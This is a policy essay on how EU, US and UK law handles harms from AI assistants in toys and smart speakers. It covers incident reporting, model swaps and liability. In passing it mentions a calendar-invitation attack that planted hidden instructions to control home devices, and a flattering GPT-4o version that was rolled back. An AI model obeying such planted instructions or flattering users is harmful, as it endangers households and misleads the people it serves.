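Article 73 contains a useful rule for products that companies can change remotely. While investigating, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has told the authorities. The draft guidance mentions software updates, changed settings and edited logs. FoloToy repaired Kumma in about a week, apparently through its servers, and such a repair can also remove evidence of what went wrong. Reporting first need not delay the repair, because the provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later. But a company could argue that an emergency fix is not part of an investigation, so the rule should also require providers to keep a copy of the faulty version.

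### What model developers have to report

Since August 2025, a separate duty in the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Developers who sign it agree to report serious harm to mental or physical health within 15 days, update an unresolved case every four weeks, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

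A report under the code contains more information than one under the product-safety law. It covers the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). In November 2025, the non-profit looked for public information about incident-reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and found none, though the companies may have had internal frameworks. OpenAI told the institute that it had plans for responding to AI incidents and could quickly roll back a model worldwide, as it did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

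A model developer could be the first to see a pattern, because it may supply 20 toymakers that each receive one complaint. But a toymaker has little reason to pass on a complaint if it could lose access to the model by doing so. The code is meant to address this by having developers follow news reports and incident databases, and give device makers and users a way to report incidents to them.

China's 2023 rules for generative AI services, which the Future of Life Institute also describes, require providers to remove unlawful output, adjust the model if necessary and report to the authorities, even if no one has been injured. A similar trigger elsewhere would catch far more harmful conversations, but its effect would depend on which content it covered, since unlawful content in China includes political speech.

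### American duties

Section 15(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act applies to manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers. They must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) when they have information that reasonably supports any of these conclusions:

- the product breaks a safety rule or ban
- it has a defect that could create a substantial hazard
- it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death

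Companies must report within 24 hours, though a company that is unsure whether it has to report can usually take up to ten working days to investigate. The duty applies even if nobody has been injured. The law does not cover cars.

Amazon, Walmart and Macy's therefore had to consider this duty when they pulled AI toys in November 2026. Removing a toy does not prove that a retailer thought it hazardous, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether any of them reported. Federal law generally prevents the CPSC from releasing such a report unless the company agrees or the agency has taken formal steps, such as accepting a recall plan. Parents can report physical dangers themselves on the agency's SaferProducts.gov website. The CPSC publishes eligible reports after giving the manufacturer a chance to comment.

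California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include injuries caused by the theft of a model or loss of control over it, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but the office will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report to a state office.

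These two laws are aimed at disasters. In California, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and must come from a listed cause: help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A faulty update that gave thousands of households a dangerous medicine dose might therefore not qualify.

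### The four incidents

The table shows which duties would apply if each incident happened today in a place the law covers and the companies knew only what is now public.

| Duty | Kumma's answers | Tesla conversation | False news summaries | Calendar attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU accident report | Not triggered: no known injury | Not triggered: no known serious harm to health | Not triggered: no known harm to health | Not triggered: researchers used their own accounts |
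| EU dangerous-product report | Arguable: advice about knives and matches could lead to injury | Not triggered: vehicle law applies, and the remark created no clear physical danger | Not triggered: no clear danger to health | Arguable: a stranger could control windows or a boiler |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Not triggered: no attack | Not triggered: no attack, and the law excludes cars | Not triggered: the model made a mistake without an attack | Not triggered: no known criminal use |
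| AI Act, high-risk systems | Not triggered: rules for toys start in 2028 | Not triggered: Article 73 excludes cars | Not triggered: not a high-risk use | Not triggered: not a high-risk use |
| AI Act, powerful models | Not triggered: no known serious harm | Not triggered: no known serious harm | Not triggered: small model, no known serious harm | Not triggered: no known serious harm |
| US section 15(b) | Arguable: the answers could count as a hazardous defect | Not triggered: the law excludes cars | Not triggered: no clear risk of injury | Arguable: the flaw could cause injury |
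| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Not triggered: no catastrophic risk | Not triggered: no catastrophic risk | Not triggered: no catastrophic risk | Not triggered: no catastrophic risk |

Whether Kumma's answers had to be reported depends on whether words can make a toy dangerous. A toy that tells a small child where to find matches makes a burn more likely, and preventing burns is an ordinary part of product safety. That makes a good case for reporting the answers about knives and matches, although FoloToy could argue that these items belonged to the household and the bear itself was harmless. The case is weaker for the sexual answers, which could harm a child without creating any physical danger.

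If a child had followed the bear's advice and been badly burned, the EU duty to report accidents would probably have applied. It covers serious harm "associated with the use of a product", which is broad enough to include advice. FoloToy would still have needed to learn about the conversation, and it gave parents no record of what the bear said.

None of these laws required anyone to report the false headlines to an authority, although the headlines may have reached far more people than Kumma did.

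### What public databases add

The OECD's public monitor lists both Kumma and the Toronto conversation. The main advantage of voluntary databases is that they can include an event without waiting for an injury or a company's report. The AI Incident Database is also public and accepts submissions from anyone.

However, the OECD's monitor relies on news reports, which leave out details about both incidents. *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* names GPT-4o but not the model snapshot or the date the toy was last changed. The car entry names only Grok. Neither entry estimates how many people used the product or received similar answers, so a reader cannot tell how often the bear failed.

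The toy entry also overstates what happened. Its AI-written summary describes dangerous instructions to "children" and lists physical injury among the types of harm. The toy gave the published answers to adult researchers, and no child is known to have been hurt. The event fits a hazard better than an incident under the OECD's own distinction. The OECD's car entry lists "business" among those affected and includes harm to reputation. Someone adding up such entries could count a test result and harm to a company's reputation alongside real injuries.

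News coverage also skews the totals. Reporters are likely to write about a teddy bear that discusses sex, but not about a speaker that tells one person the wrong dose of a medicine. The databases are useful for finding cases to investigate, but they don't reliably measure how often products fail or whether they are getting safer.

### Few injuries or few reports?

Britain's product regulator, OPSS, found little evidence of physical harm from AI in consumer products. It said such harm was possible in theory, so it was important to monitor and report AI hazards. The scarcity of evidence could mean that AI rarely injures people, or that nobody connects the injuries to AI.

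Suppose built-in assistants contributed to 400 injuries a year in Britain. If families noticed the connection in one case in ten, told the manufacturer in a fifth of those cases, and the manufacturer passed on a quarter of what it heard, the regulator would receive two reports. It would also receive two if there were only two injuries and both were reported. The regulator can therefore learn little about the number of injuries from the number of reports until someone has measured how many cases go unreported.

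Many cases probably go unrecorded. A hospital may record that a child burned a hand on a match, but not that a toy had explained how to light it. An owner may blame themselves for a wrong alarm. British law requires companies to report dangerous products but has no general equivalent of the EU's duty to report serious accidents. Privacy violations and offensive replies often leave a recording or a screenshot, so evidence of non-physical harm may be growing partly because such harm is easier to document.

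Serious physical harm is probably still rare. Until recently, most assistants could only talk, play music and control simple devices, and journalists would probably have reported a death clearly linked to one. This is much weaker evidence about minor injuries, and about the coming years, as assistants gain control of ovens and other appliances.

OPSS could learn more by asking a sample of hospitals to record whether an AI product had given advice or acted before an injury. It could also ask large manufacturers how many safety complaints they receive about their assistants. OPSS says Britain's new product-safety legislation includes powers to keep the rules up to date with technologies such as AI. Ministers could use those powers to introduce an accident-reporting duty.

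### What a useful report would contain

An investigator looking at Kumma would need the exact model snapshot and the versions of the system prompt and filters. The date and time of the last change to any of these would help show whether an update caused the fault. The number of other toys with the same setup would show how many children might be at risk, and the full conversation would show whether the bear raised the subject itself or a researcher led it there.

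Companies would have to save this information before anything goes wrong. Lölfing's *Part 2* advises manufacturers to be ready to review product logs after an accident, and Osborne Clarke's *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026) recommends audit trails that keep up with changes in a product. Device makers would need contracts with assistant providers that give them access to these records.

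The most serious objection concerns conversation logs. A toy may record a child's secrets, and a speaker may record a visitor who never agreed to it. A thief could steal the logs, and an abusive partner could read them. The EU's complaint register is a reasonable model because it may hold only the personal data needed to investigate, and for no more than five years. Companies could delete conversations after a short time unless there is a complaint or an injury, and remove names before sending any to a regulator. Privacy is no reason to leave out version numbers and change dates, since they reveal nothing about the family.

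Amazon and Google can record which version gave each answer fairly easily, but a small toymaker might struggle. Osborne Clarke points out that one incident involving a consumer robot can create liability under four EU laws, and manufacturers could end up reporting it several times. A single form sent to every relevant authority would save them much of that work.

Companies may also worry that a detailed report will help people sue them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has said that reporting a serious incident involving a powerful model is not an admission of wrongdoing, but lawyers could still use the facts if they obtained them. Most of the duties begin when a company learns of a problem, so a company worried about lawsuits can have less to report by not looking for problems. Requiring every manufacturer to keep version records and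 investigate complaints would reduce that advantage.

Regulators also have to handle the volume of reports. In its draft guidance, the Commission defends the focus on serious incidents as a way to filter out reports that need no action. Without that limit, the invented company with 4 million speakers would file about 2,900 reports a year. Automatic detection would add many more. Software that wrongly flagged 1% of the company's conversations would produce 80,000 false alarms a day. A bad update that caused 2,900 harmful replies in one day would then raise that day's total by less than 4%, and an unusually busy Saturday could cause the same increase.

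Companies could instead send individual reports only for injuries and clear dangers, and count other safety complaints by day and version. The code of practice for powerful models already lets developers combine similar incidents in one report. These counts would take little work to produce. If complaints jumped from 3 to 300 the day after a company replaced a model, the regulator would know which version to ask about.

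## Can product-safety law catch a change in behaviour?

A regulator that knows which model version caused a jump in complaints still needs the legal power to act. An invented case shows how far that power goes. A family buys a home speaker in October 2025. Fourteen months later, the company that runs the assistant replaces the language model on its servers, and harmful replies to children rise from 1 to 3 in every 1,000 conversations. In some of these replies the assistant tells a child where to find matches, and in others it tells a lonely child that nobody likes her. Nothing on the speaker itself has changed, and nobody has reported an injury. One company put its brand on the speaker, a second runs the assistant, and a third trained the new model.

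The table gives the most likely answers under each law as it stood in December 2026.

| Question | EU product-safety law | EU AI Act | US law | British law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the remote model part of the product? | Probably counts through its effect on the speaker | It can be, but the speaker is probably not high-risk | Untested | Unclear, but new rules could include it |
| Does safety include psychological harm? | Yes | Yes, if severe | Doubtful | Unclear |
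| Does the swap reopen the safety assessment? | Perhaps, with an exception for wireless products | Only for high-risk systems | No general duty | No explicit duty |
| Who is responsible? | The device maker, and perhaps whoever made the swap | The provider of a high-risk system | Manufacturer, importer, distributor and retailer | The producer, including anyone who affects safety |
| Can an authority test the model and have it changed back? | It can order a remedy, but access to the model is uncertain | Strong powers, mainly over high-risk systems | It can order a repair, but slowly | It can order a recall, but access to the model is uncertain |

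### Few speakers will count as high-risk

Most of the AI Act's product rules apply only to high-risk systems. To count as high-risk, the speaker's AI, like a talking toy's, must be a safety component or a regulated product in itself, and the product must need an outside assessment before sale.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), AI can be a safety component either because it is meant to prevent harm or because its failure would endanger people or property. The draft gives two household examples. AI that helps a gas appliance burn fuel efficiently would qualify if a malfunction could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. AI that plans heating around a family's habits would not qualify, because a malfunction would only leave the family cold or raise its bills.

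Some of the draft's wording fits the speaker case well. A remote service can be high-risk, wrong output can count as a malfunction, and harm to health includes psychological trauma that significantly affects someone's ability to carry out ordinary tasks. But the companies would have two good defences. They could rely on the exclusion for AI meant only for assistance or convenience, and speaker makers can usually assess their own products without an outside body. In *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, William Fry also expects most smart-home appliances to fall outside the high-risk category.

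The timetable would protect the companies anyway, because the duties for AI in regulated products do not start until August 2028, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They include telling people that they are talking to an AI system, which the speaker could do with either model.

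### Is the server part of the speaker?

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), defines a product as "any item" for consumers, whether or not it connects to other items. It does not cover services. The assistant provider could argue that the model on its server is a service, but this argument has limited force because a safety assessment must consider "non-embedded items" that are meant to determine, change or complete how the product works. The model determines almost everything the speaker says, so an authority could treat the speaker as the product and judge it by its replies when connected.

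British law is less clear. The main rules in Great Britain date from 2005 and do not mention AI. Parliament passed a new act in July 2025 that defines a product as a tangible item but allows rules about intangible components, according to Jones Day's *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill Receives Royal Assent* (2025). Section 2 of the *Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025* (2025) includes software among these components. It also lets ministers impose duties on anyone "carrying out activities in relation to a product", which could include a model developer. But ministers have to make those rules first. Northern Ireland already applies the EU regulation, which is newer than the main rules in Great Britain.

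The US Consumer Product Safety Act covers articles that people use around the home, and their component parts. Whether a remote model is a component part remains untested. But the CPSC has treated faulty software as a reason for a recall. In 2014 Nest recalled about 440,000 smoke alarms because a feature for silencing them with a wave of the hand could switch on by accident. Owners kept their alarms, and Nest turned the feature off with an update over the internet.

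The Nest case shows that the CPSC can accept a remote repair. It supports a case against the speaker less strongly, because the faulty software was on the alarm itself and the danger was a fire.

### Matches and insults

The replies about matches are easier to bring under product-safety law, because a child could get burned. Whether the law covers the insults depends on whether it protects mental health.

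A recital in the EU regulation states that safety assessments should take account of the risk that connected products pose to mental health, especially children's. Recitals are introductory passages that explain the law but do not impose duties. Courts can use them to interpret the binding articles, which protect consumers' "health and safety". A company would struggle to argue that that phrase excludes mental health.

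In Britain, it is unclear whether product-safety law covers psychological harm. Madders (2025), then the responsible minister, told Parliament that under the 2025 act a product's risks are assessed in intended and foreseeable use. The act refers to health but does not specify whether this includes mental health. In *The UK’s new product safety framework* (2026), a consultation on replacing the 2005 rules, the UK government mentions "possible psychological harms" from AI products and asks for evidence. It does not propose a test for deciding when such harm makes a product unsafe.

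American law defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. A lawyer could argue that depression is an illness, but Steinberg describes an agency that looks for physical hazards, which suggests that this argument would face resistance. AI Frontiers' *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* calls the CPSC's frameworks outdated for home robots, and Becher (2025), in *AI Is Getting Physical — and the Law Can’t Keep Up*, notes that no single American agency governs such devices. President Trump also removed three CPSC commissioners in 2025, and by that autumn only one member remained, so the commission was unlikely to take on a difficult new kind of case.

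Even where the law covers psychological harm, a tripling does not prove that the speaker is dangerous. The EU regulation defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so the risk has risen. But a safe product may carry minimal, acceptable risks, and a product is not dangerous merely because a less risky one exists. The companies could argue that their old model was such a less risky product.

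The authority would therefore have to show that 3 harmful replies in 1,000 conversations is too many in itself. For a speaker that children use, it would have a good chance of doing so. It might also conclude that the old model's rate of 1 in 1,000 was already too high, in which case restoring that model would not be enough.

### When a model swap counts as a new product

The EU regulation requires manufacturers to consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" when they assess its safety. A speaker company that already plans to replace the AI model it launches with would therefore find it hard to justify assessing only that model. But the wording does not set how often the company must repeat the assessment.

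The rule on substantial modification is more specific. A physical or digital change after sale counts as substantial if it affects safety and meets three conditions:

- the initial risk assessment did not foresee it
- it creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or raises the level of risk
- consumers did not make it themselves or have it made for their own use

The swap raises the risk, and the family did not ask for it. The dispute would be over whether the manufacturer had foreseen it. If the original assessment says, "We may replace the language model from time to time," the manufacturer could argue that it foresaw the change, so the modification is not substantial. On that reading, a manufacturer could excuse every later swap by writing one vague sentence before launch. A better reading would require the manufacturer to have foreseen the kind of change and its effect on safety.

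Wireless speakers also fall under the EU's radio-equipment law, and many provisions of the product-safety regulation do not apply to products covered by a specific safety law of this kind. The general requirement to sell only safe products still applies to risks that the specific law does not cover, but the rule on substantial modification, read literally, does not apply at all. The most detailed European rule on changed products may therefore not cover wireless speakers, whose behaviour is among the easiest to change.

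An authority could look to the Blue Guide, the European Commission's non-binding manual on product law, which treats a product as new after changes that significantly alter its original performance or purpose. If shops still sell the same speaker, the authority could also avoid the question of whether older ones have been modified. Each newly sold speaker connects to the new AI model, and selling it is lawful only if it is safe now. A server-side repair for these speakers would normally fix the older ones too.

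US law imposes no general duty to reassess a consumer product after it changes. Manufacturers of children's products must have them retested after a material change that could affect compliance with a safety rule, but a family speaker is not usually a children's product. Even for a toy, this duty would add little, because retesting covers only the existing safety rules, and those rules do not cover conversation.

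### Who answers for the swap

If one company had made the speaker, run the assistant and trained the model, responsibility in Europe would be fairly simple. The manufacturer must keep its technical documentation up to date and act if it has reason to believe that a product it has sold is dangerous. It would not matter whether its own change was a substantial modification.

The rule matters more when, as here, another company makes the change. If the rule applies, the assistant provider takes on a manufacturer's duties for the part it modified, or for the whole speaker if the modification affects the speaker's safety. This wording is confusing because a modification is substantial only if it affects safety, so a literal reading would make anyone who substantially modifies a product responsible for all of it. The introduction to the regulation suggests a narrower rule, which makes the provider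 responsible only for its own part if it can prove that the rest is unaffected.

The responsibility of model developers is harder to determine. If the assistant provider uses an alias and the developer points it to a new model, the developer has changed the speaker's behaviour. But the developer may not know that any speaker depends on the alias, or that children talk to the speaker. The assistant provider is the better company to hold responsible, since it chose the alias and could have requested a fixed snapshot.

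The British consultation proposes a broader definition of "producer", which would include anyone in the supply chain whose activities may change a product's risk, before or after sale, and specifically anyone who modifies it digitally. This avoids the EU's dispute about what the manufacturer foresaw. A developer that supplies a model to thousands of businesses could still argue that it is not in the supply chain of every speaker that uses the model.

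In the United States, manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers can all have product-safety duties, but the shop that sold the speaker cannot change anything on the server, so the CPSC would need to reach the companies that can.

### Testing the model and ordering a fix

An EU authority can buy a smart speaker anonymously and test its replies. It can also ask for technical information, including access to "embedded software". Because the EU's market-surveillance regulation uses this term, a company could object that a model on a server is not embedded in the speaker. The authority could keep testing through the microphone, but it would need thousands of conversations to measure a behaviour that occurs at a rate of 3 in 1,000. The provider could run that many in a few hours through its own systems.

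The authority would need the old model to prove that replacing it made the speaker worse, but not to show that the speaker is dangerous today. No general product-safety duty requires the provider to keep the old model available for tests.

If the authority finds the speaker dangerous, it can require the companies to correct the fault. It would usually specify the result and let them choose the method, such as restoring the old model, adding a filter or turning off the assistant for children. This flexibility is sensible because the old model could have its own security weaknesses. But the authority should ask for new test results before it closes the case, since a filter that stops the insults might not stop the advice about matches.

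The Department for Business and Trade's companion paper on enforcement, *The UK's new core product regulation market surveillance and enforcement framework*, proposes powers to buy and test products, demand information, suspend supply and order recalls. Ministers could also restrict sales temporarily if a product might pose a serious risk but the evidence was still incomplete. A sales restriction would help with a doubtful chemical in a new toy, but it would not help the family in this case, because the bad model would keep running in the speakers people already own. An emergency power for connected products would need to include suspending a function on the server.

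The government promised a response within 12 weeks of the consultation's close on 23 June 2026, but does not appear to have published one by early December. Keir Starmer's government, which made the proposals, has since left office. On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee criticised British AI law more broadly in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The gaps it lists include the lack of legal powers to access models and to stop them. The committee is mainly concerned with the most capable models, but an inspector examining a faulty smart speaker would lack the same powers.

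The CPSC can order a company to repair, replace or refund a hazardous product, but only after a formal hearing. It usually negotiates a recall instead. When a company contests the case, the process can take years. The agency began a case against Amazon in July 2021 over dangerous goods from other sellers and issued its final order in January 2025. In that time, a manufacturer could replace the AI model in a speaker a dozen times, and the model that caused the complaint might be gone before the first hearing.

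### Approving changes before they happen

American medical-device law lets manufacturers get approval for some changes in advance. Since 2022 the Food and Drug Administration has had the legal power to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. For AI devices, the plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. A significant change outside the plan needs a new review.

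For example, a company might sell software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on scans from more hospitals, provided the new version finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than the old one. The FDA can judge this plan because the software has one task and doctors can check its answers.

A home assistant has no such single task. It answers questions about homework, medicine and football, and one model may be better than another at homework but worse at medicine. Google's release notes for Gemini for Home show that model swaps are also frequent. Approving each plan only once would reduce the work, but product regulators would still need to review plans for thousands of devices, and companies might delay useful fixes that their plans did not cover.

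Full advance approval is therefore a poor fit for general-purpose assistants. A narrower plan could work if it covered only a few serious harms, such as sexual replies to children and dangerous advice about medicines or fire. The company could write the plan before launch, keep it with its technical documentation and give it to inspectors on request. The plan would specify the tests for every model swap, the highest acceptable failure rates and the conditions for restoring the old version.

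A gradual release could be part of the plan. Suppose the invented company's 4 million speakers have 8 million conversations a day, and one in 20 involves a child. If the provider gave the new model to 1% of speakers for two days, it would collect about 8,000 conversations with children. It would expect 8 harmful replies if the new model was as safe as the old one, and 24 if the rate had tripled. If the provider withdrew the model at 17 harmful replies, it would catch the tripling about 94% of the time and wrongly withdraw an equally safe model less than 1% of the time.

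The trial would cause about 16 extra harmful replies, compared with 800 a day after a full release. The provider should still start with simulated conversations, to find obvious faults before children do. It would also need people to check the replies its software flagged.

European law already contains parts of this approach. For high-risk systems that keep learning, the AI Act does not treat a change as a substantial modification if the provider set it out in advance and included it in the original assessment. Regulators could read "foreseen" in the product-safety regulation similarly. A company would then have foreseen a model swap only if it had described the change, the tests and the limits beforehand, so a vague sentence about replacing models from time to time would not protect it.

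### Enforce the old rules or write new ones?

People who favour broad, technology-neutral duties can point to the European requirement to sell only safe products, which already covers much of the speaker case without mentioning chatbots. A broad duty also covers hazards nobody predicted, while detailed rules can arrive late, as the EU's high-risk AI rules have. The Department for Business and Trade says that letting producers assess their own products brings new ones to market sooner and more cheaply than lengthy approvals would.

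Detailed rules also need enforcement. The British Toy and Hobby Association's latest tests of toys from online marketplaces found that 90% failed to meet British legal requirements, according to the UK government. Those toys broke existing rules, so a new rule about language models would not have made them safer.

The same figure shows a weakness in relying on broad duties. If inspectors cannot keep up with toys that break well-known physical standards, they are unlikely to notice a server-side change that leaves no trace on the product. The consumer group Which? wants heavy penalties and a stronger, independent regulator, according to Sciallis in *Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) consultation*. Both would help, but even a better-funded regulator could not investigate a change it had no way of hearing about.

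Critics of rules that focus on the moment of sale want checks to continue afterwards. At a summit in Singapore in 2026, industry and academic leaders warned about failures in robots and other physical AI systems, and MLex (2026) reports growing pressure for continuous testing and monitoring instead of one-time certification. The speaker case supports the critics on testing, because even a perfect assessment in October 2025 would have described a model that no longer answered users by December 2026.

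Product-safety law still applies after a product is sold, and the critics are less convincing when they suggest otherwise. The EU definition of a safe product covers the whole period of use, and for decades manufacturers have had to recall dangerous products. After the sale, the authority's main problem is a lack of information about the model.

Fairly small additions could fix this in Europe. Companies could keep a dated record of changes and preserve each old model for six months so that officials can test it. Lawmakers could give inspectors access to remote software that controls a product, and apply the rule on substantial modification to wireless products. None of this would require a regulator to approve every update. Britain could include the same measures in its new framework, and Consumer Scotland's *Response to consultation on the UK's new product safety framework* already welcomes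 the inclusion of AI components.

The United States needs a larger change. Better enforcement could deal with the advice about matches, because burns already count as injuries under the law. It would probably not help the child the speaker insulted unless Congress or the courts made clear that psychological harm also counts.

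## Who pays when an update makes a product harmful

A regulator can make a company repair a speaker, but a family whose child burned a hand usually has to claim compensation itself. In an ordinary negligence claim, the family has to show that the company was careless, which is difficult when the mistake happened inside a model on a distant server. *Strict liability*, or liability without fault, removes that requirement. The family has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. If a kettle explodes because of a hidden crack, the maker has to pay for the damage even if it ran its factory carefully.

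EU countries have had this kind of liability under a 1985 directive that lawmakers wrote with physical goods in mind. Its replacement, the Product Liability Directive, covers products that first reach the EU market on or after 9 December 2026. The binding rules are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), and the recitals that explain them are in the adopted text, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024).

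### Software, servers and voice assistants

In product-safety law, a company can argue that a model on its server is a service and not part of the speaker. The new directive makes this argument much harder. It defines software as a product, and its recitals include AI systems and software used over a network in that definition. A digital service also counts as a component if the product cannot perform one of its functions without it. The recitals give the example of a voice assistant used to control products.

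The device maker is responsible for such a component if it is within the maker's *control*, which includes components the maker supplies or authorises another company to supply. Making a connection possible is not enough. If an oven works with Google's speakers but its maker does not present Gemini as part of the oven, the maker has a good argument that it is not responsible for Gemini's commands. But a television maker that presents a video app as part of the set is responsible for the app, even if the owner has to download it from another company.

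Under the 1985 directive, a maker could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. The new directive keeps this defence except for defects caused by software, updates, connected services or substantial modifications within the maker's control.

### Updates that never arrive

A maker also loses this defence if its product became dangerous because it lacked an update needed for safety. The directive does not require anyone to provide updates, but a company that leaves a weakness open may have to pay for the damage. Suppose a stranger uses a calendar invitation to open a family's windows through an assistant, and rain ruins the floor. The stranger's wrongdoing would not reduce the company's liability for the defect. If the family had carelessly ignored an update that fixed the weakness, the company might pay less or nothing. If the fix had to be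 made on the company's own servers, the family would have had nothing to install, so the company could not blame them for its absence.

Companies have another defence if even the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. A company would find this hard to argue about hidden instructions, which researchers have discussed publicly since 2022. Finland plans to keep excluding this defence, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

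Claims normally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. Most updates do not restart the ten-year period. A maker that ends support after five years may still be able to send updates, so a court might have to decide whether the maker still controls the product.

### Which losses count

The table applies the directive's rules to the kinds of harm that built-in assistants could cause, assuming that a defect caused each one.

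| What happens | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A child follows an assistant's advice and burns a hand | Yes, as personal injury |
| A toy's insults contribute to depression that a doctor diagnoses | Yes, as medically recognised psychological harm |
| A toy upsets a child for an evening | No |
| An assistant starts an oven by mistake and a fire damages the kitchen | Yes, but not the defective product itself |
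| An assistant deletes family photos | Yes, but there may be nothing to pay if a free back-up exists |
| A wrong alarm makes someone miss a flight | No, because the loss is only financial |
| A camera's description exposes someone's private life | No, though privacy law may help |
| An assistant treats people differently because of their ethnicity | No, though discrimination law may help |

The directive also excludes property that people use only for work, and data that they use even partly for work. National law determines whether an injured person can claim for pain and suffering. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that in Austria small claims become more worthwhile because claimants no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage themselves.

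### Advice and behaviour

A company could argue that an assistant's advice about matches is information, which the recitals exclude from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader was hurt. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product under the 1985 directive.

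Unlike a newspaper, an assistant composes a reply to a particular child, and producing replies is the software's main function. The recitals also state that software can cause damage "through its execution". The family therefore probably has the better argument, but European courts have not settled the point.

The court would then have to decide whether the speaker was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. It would consider how children can be expected to use the speaker, and a warning on the box would not make a dangerous speaker safe.

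The legal scholar Mindy Duffourc argues that tests for defects were not designed to judge the behaviour of AI products. An engineer can compare a cracked kettle with its design, or compare that design with a safer one. But a smart speaker might give harmful replies in 3 of every 1,000 conversations even though no part is broken and nobody wrote those replies in advance.

A court could judge a smart speaker by the single reply in dispute. Telling a small child how to light a match would then be a defect even if the speaker used the safest model available. Or the court could judge how often the model fails, as it might judge the side effects of a medicine. A family suing the company would then need evidence from thousands of conversations, and the company could reply that no model is perfect.

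The recitals somewhat support the family's position, because they make a manufacturer responsible for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. But they do not set an acceptable failure rate or specify which of the two approaches applies.

### Two speakers and one update

Suppose that in March 2027 an assistant provider replaces the AI model that a smart speaker uses with one from a new developer. In April the assistant tells a seven-year-old where to find matches and how to strike them. The child burns a hand, and the family's losses total €20,000. The device maker, the assistant provider and the model developer are three separate companies. The family's chances of compensation depend heavily on whether the speaker dates from 2024 or 2027.

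| Question | Speaker sold in 2024 | Speaker sold in 2027 | What courts have not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which law covers the speaker? | The 1985 directive, unless the swap makes it a new product | The new directive, if it first reached the EU market on or after 9 December 2026 | Whether an update can bring an old speaker under the new law |
| Is the swap a substantial modification? | Possibly | Possibly, but the family does not need to prove it | Whether a new model changes a speaker's "performance" |
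| Is the device maker liable for the new model? | Probably not under the old law | Probably | Whether agreeing to an assistant means agreeing to each later model |
| Is the model developer liable? | Perhaps, if the model is a separate new product | Probably, if the model was defective | When a new version counts as a new product |

For the 2024 speaker, the device maker can argue under the 1985 directive that the defect did not exist when it supplied the speaker. The family would therefore want to show that the swap was a substantial modification that made the speaker a new product.

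The new directive takes its test for substantial modification from product-safety law. If that test doesn't apply to wireless speakers, which is possible, the directive's own test applies. Under that test, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in an unforeseen way and, as in product-safety law, create or change a hazard or raise the risk. Replacing a simple command system with a language model would be a fairly strong example of substantial modification, stronger than replacing one language model with another, which leaves the speaker doing the same jobs.

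Even a substantial modification might not bring the speaker under the new law. The recitals treat a substantially modified product as new and as "made available" at the time of the change. But under the binding text, coverage depends on when a product was "placed on the market", defined as its *first* supply in the EU, which for this speaker was in 2024. The company's reading fits that definition better, although the family's is closer to the recitals' purpose.

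The family could avoid this dispute by claiming against the model developer. Software can itself be a product, so a model first supplied in Europe in 2027 could fall under the new directive even if the speaker does not. If the developer had released the same model in Europe in October 2026, it could argue that the old law applies to the model too. The family could also bring a negligence claim under national law.

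The maker of the 2027 speaker cannot defend itself by pointing out that the model was safe when the family bought the speaker, because the assistant is part of the product and the maker agreed to include it. The maker might argue that it never agreed to this particular model, but that argument looks weak if the maker sells the assistant as part of the speaker and lets the provider choose the model.

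Which law applies depends on when the importer supplied the speaker to the shop, not when the shop sold it. If an importer supplied this speaker in November 2026 and the shop sold it in January 2027, the old law would still cover it. Two families could buy identical speakers on the same day and have different rights, if one speaker was supplied before the new law began to apply and the other after.

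### Dividing the bill

If all three companies are liable for the 2027 speaker, the family can claim the full €20,000 from any one of them. If it claims from the device maker and a court later decides that the assistant provider should bear 70% of the loss, the device maker could recover €14,000 from the provider. If the provider had gone bankrupt, the device maker would bear that loss instead of the family. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, its importer can also be liable.

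The companies can divide the cost between themselves by contract, but they cannot use a contract to limit what they owe the family. A device maker can also agree not to recover money from a small software company whose component was defective. This helps small developers, though it may give them less reason to test.

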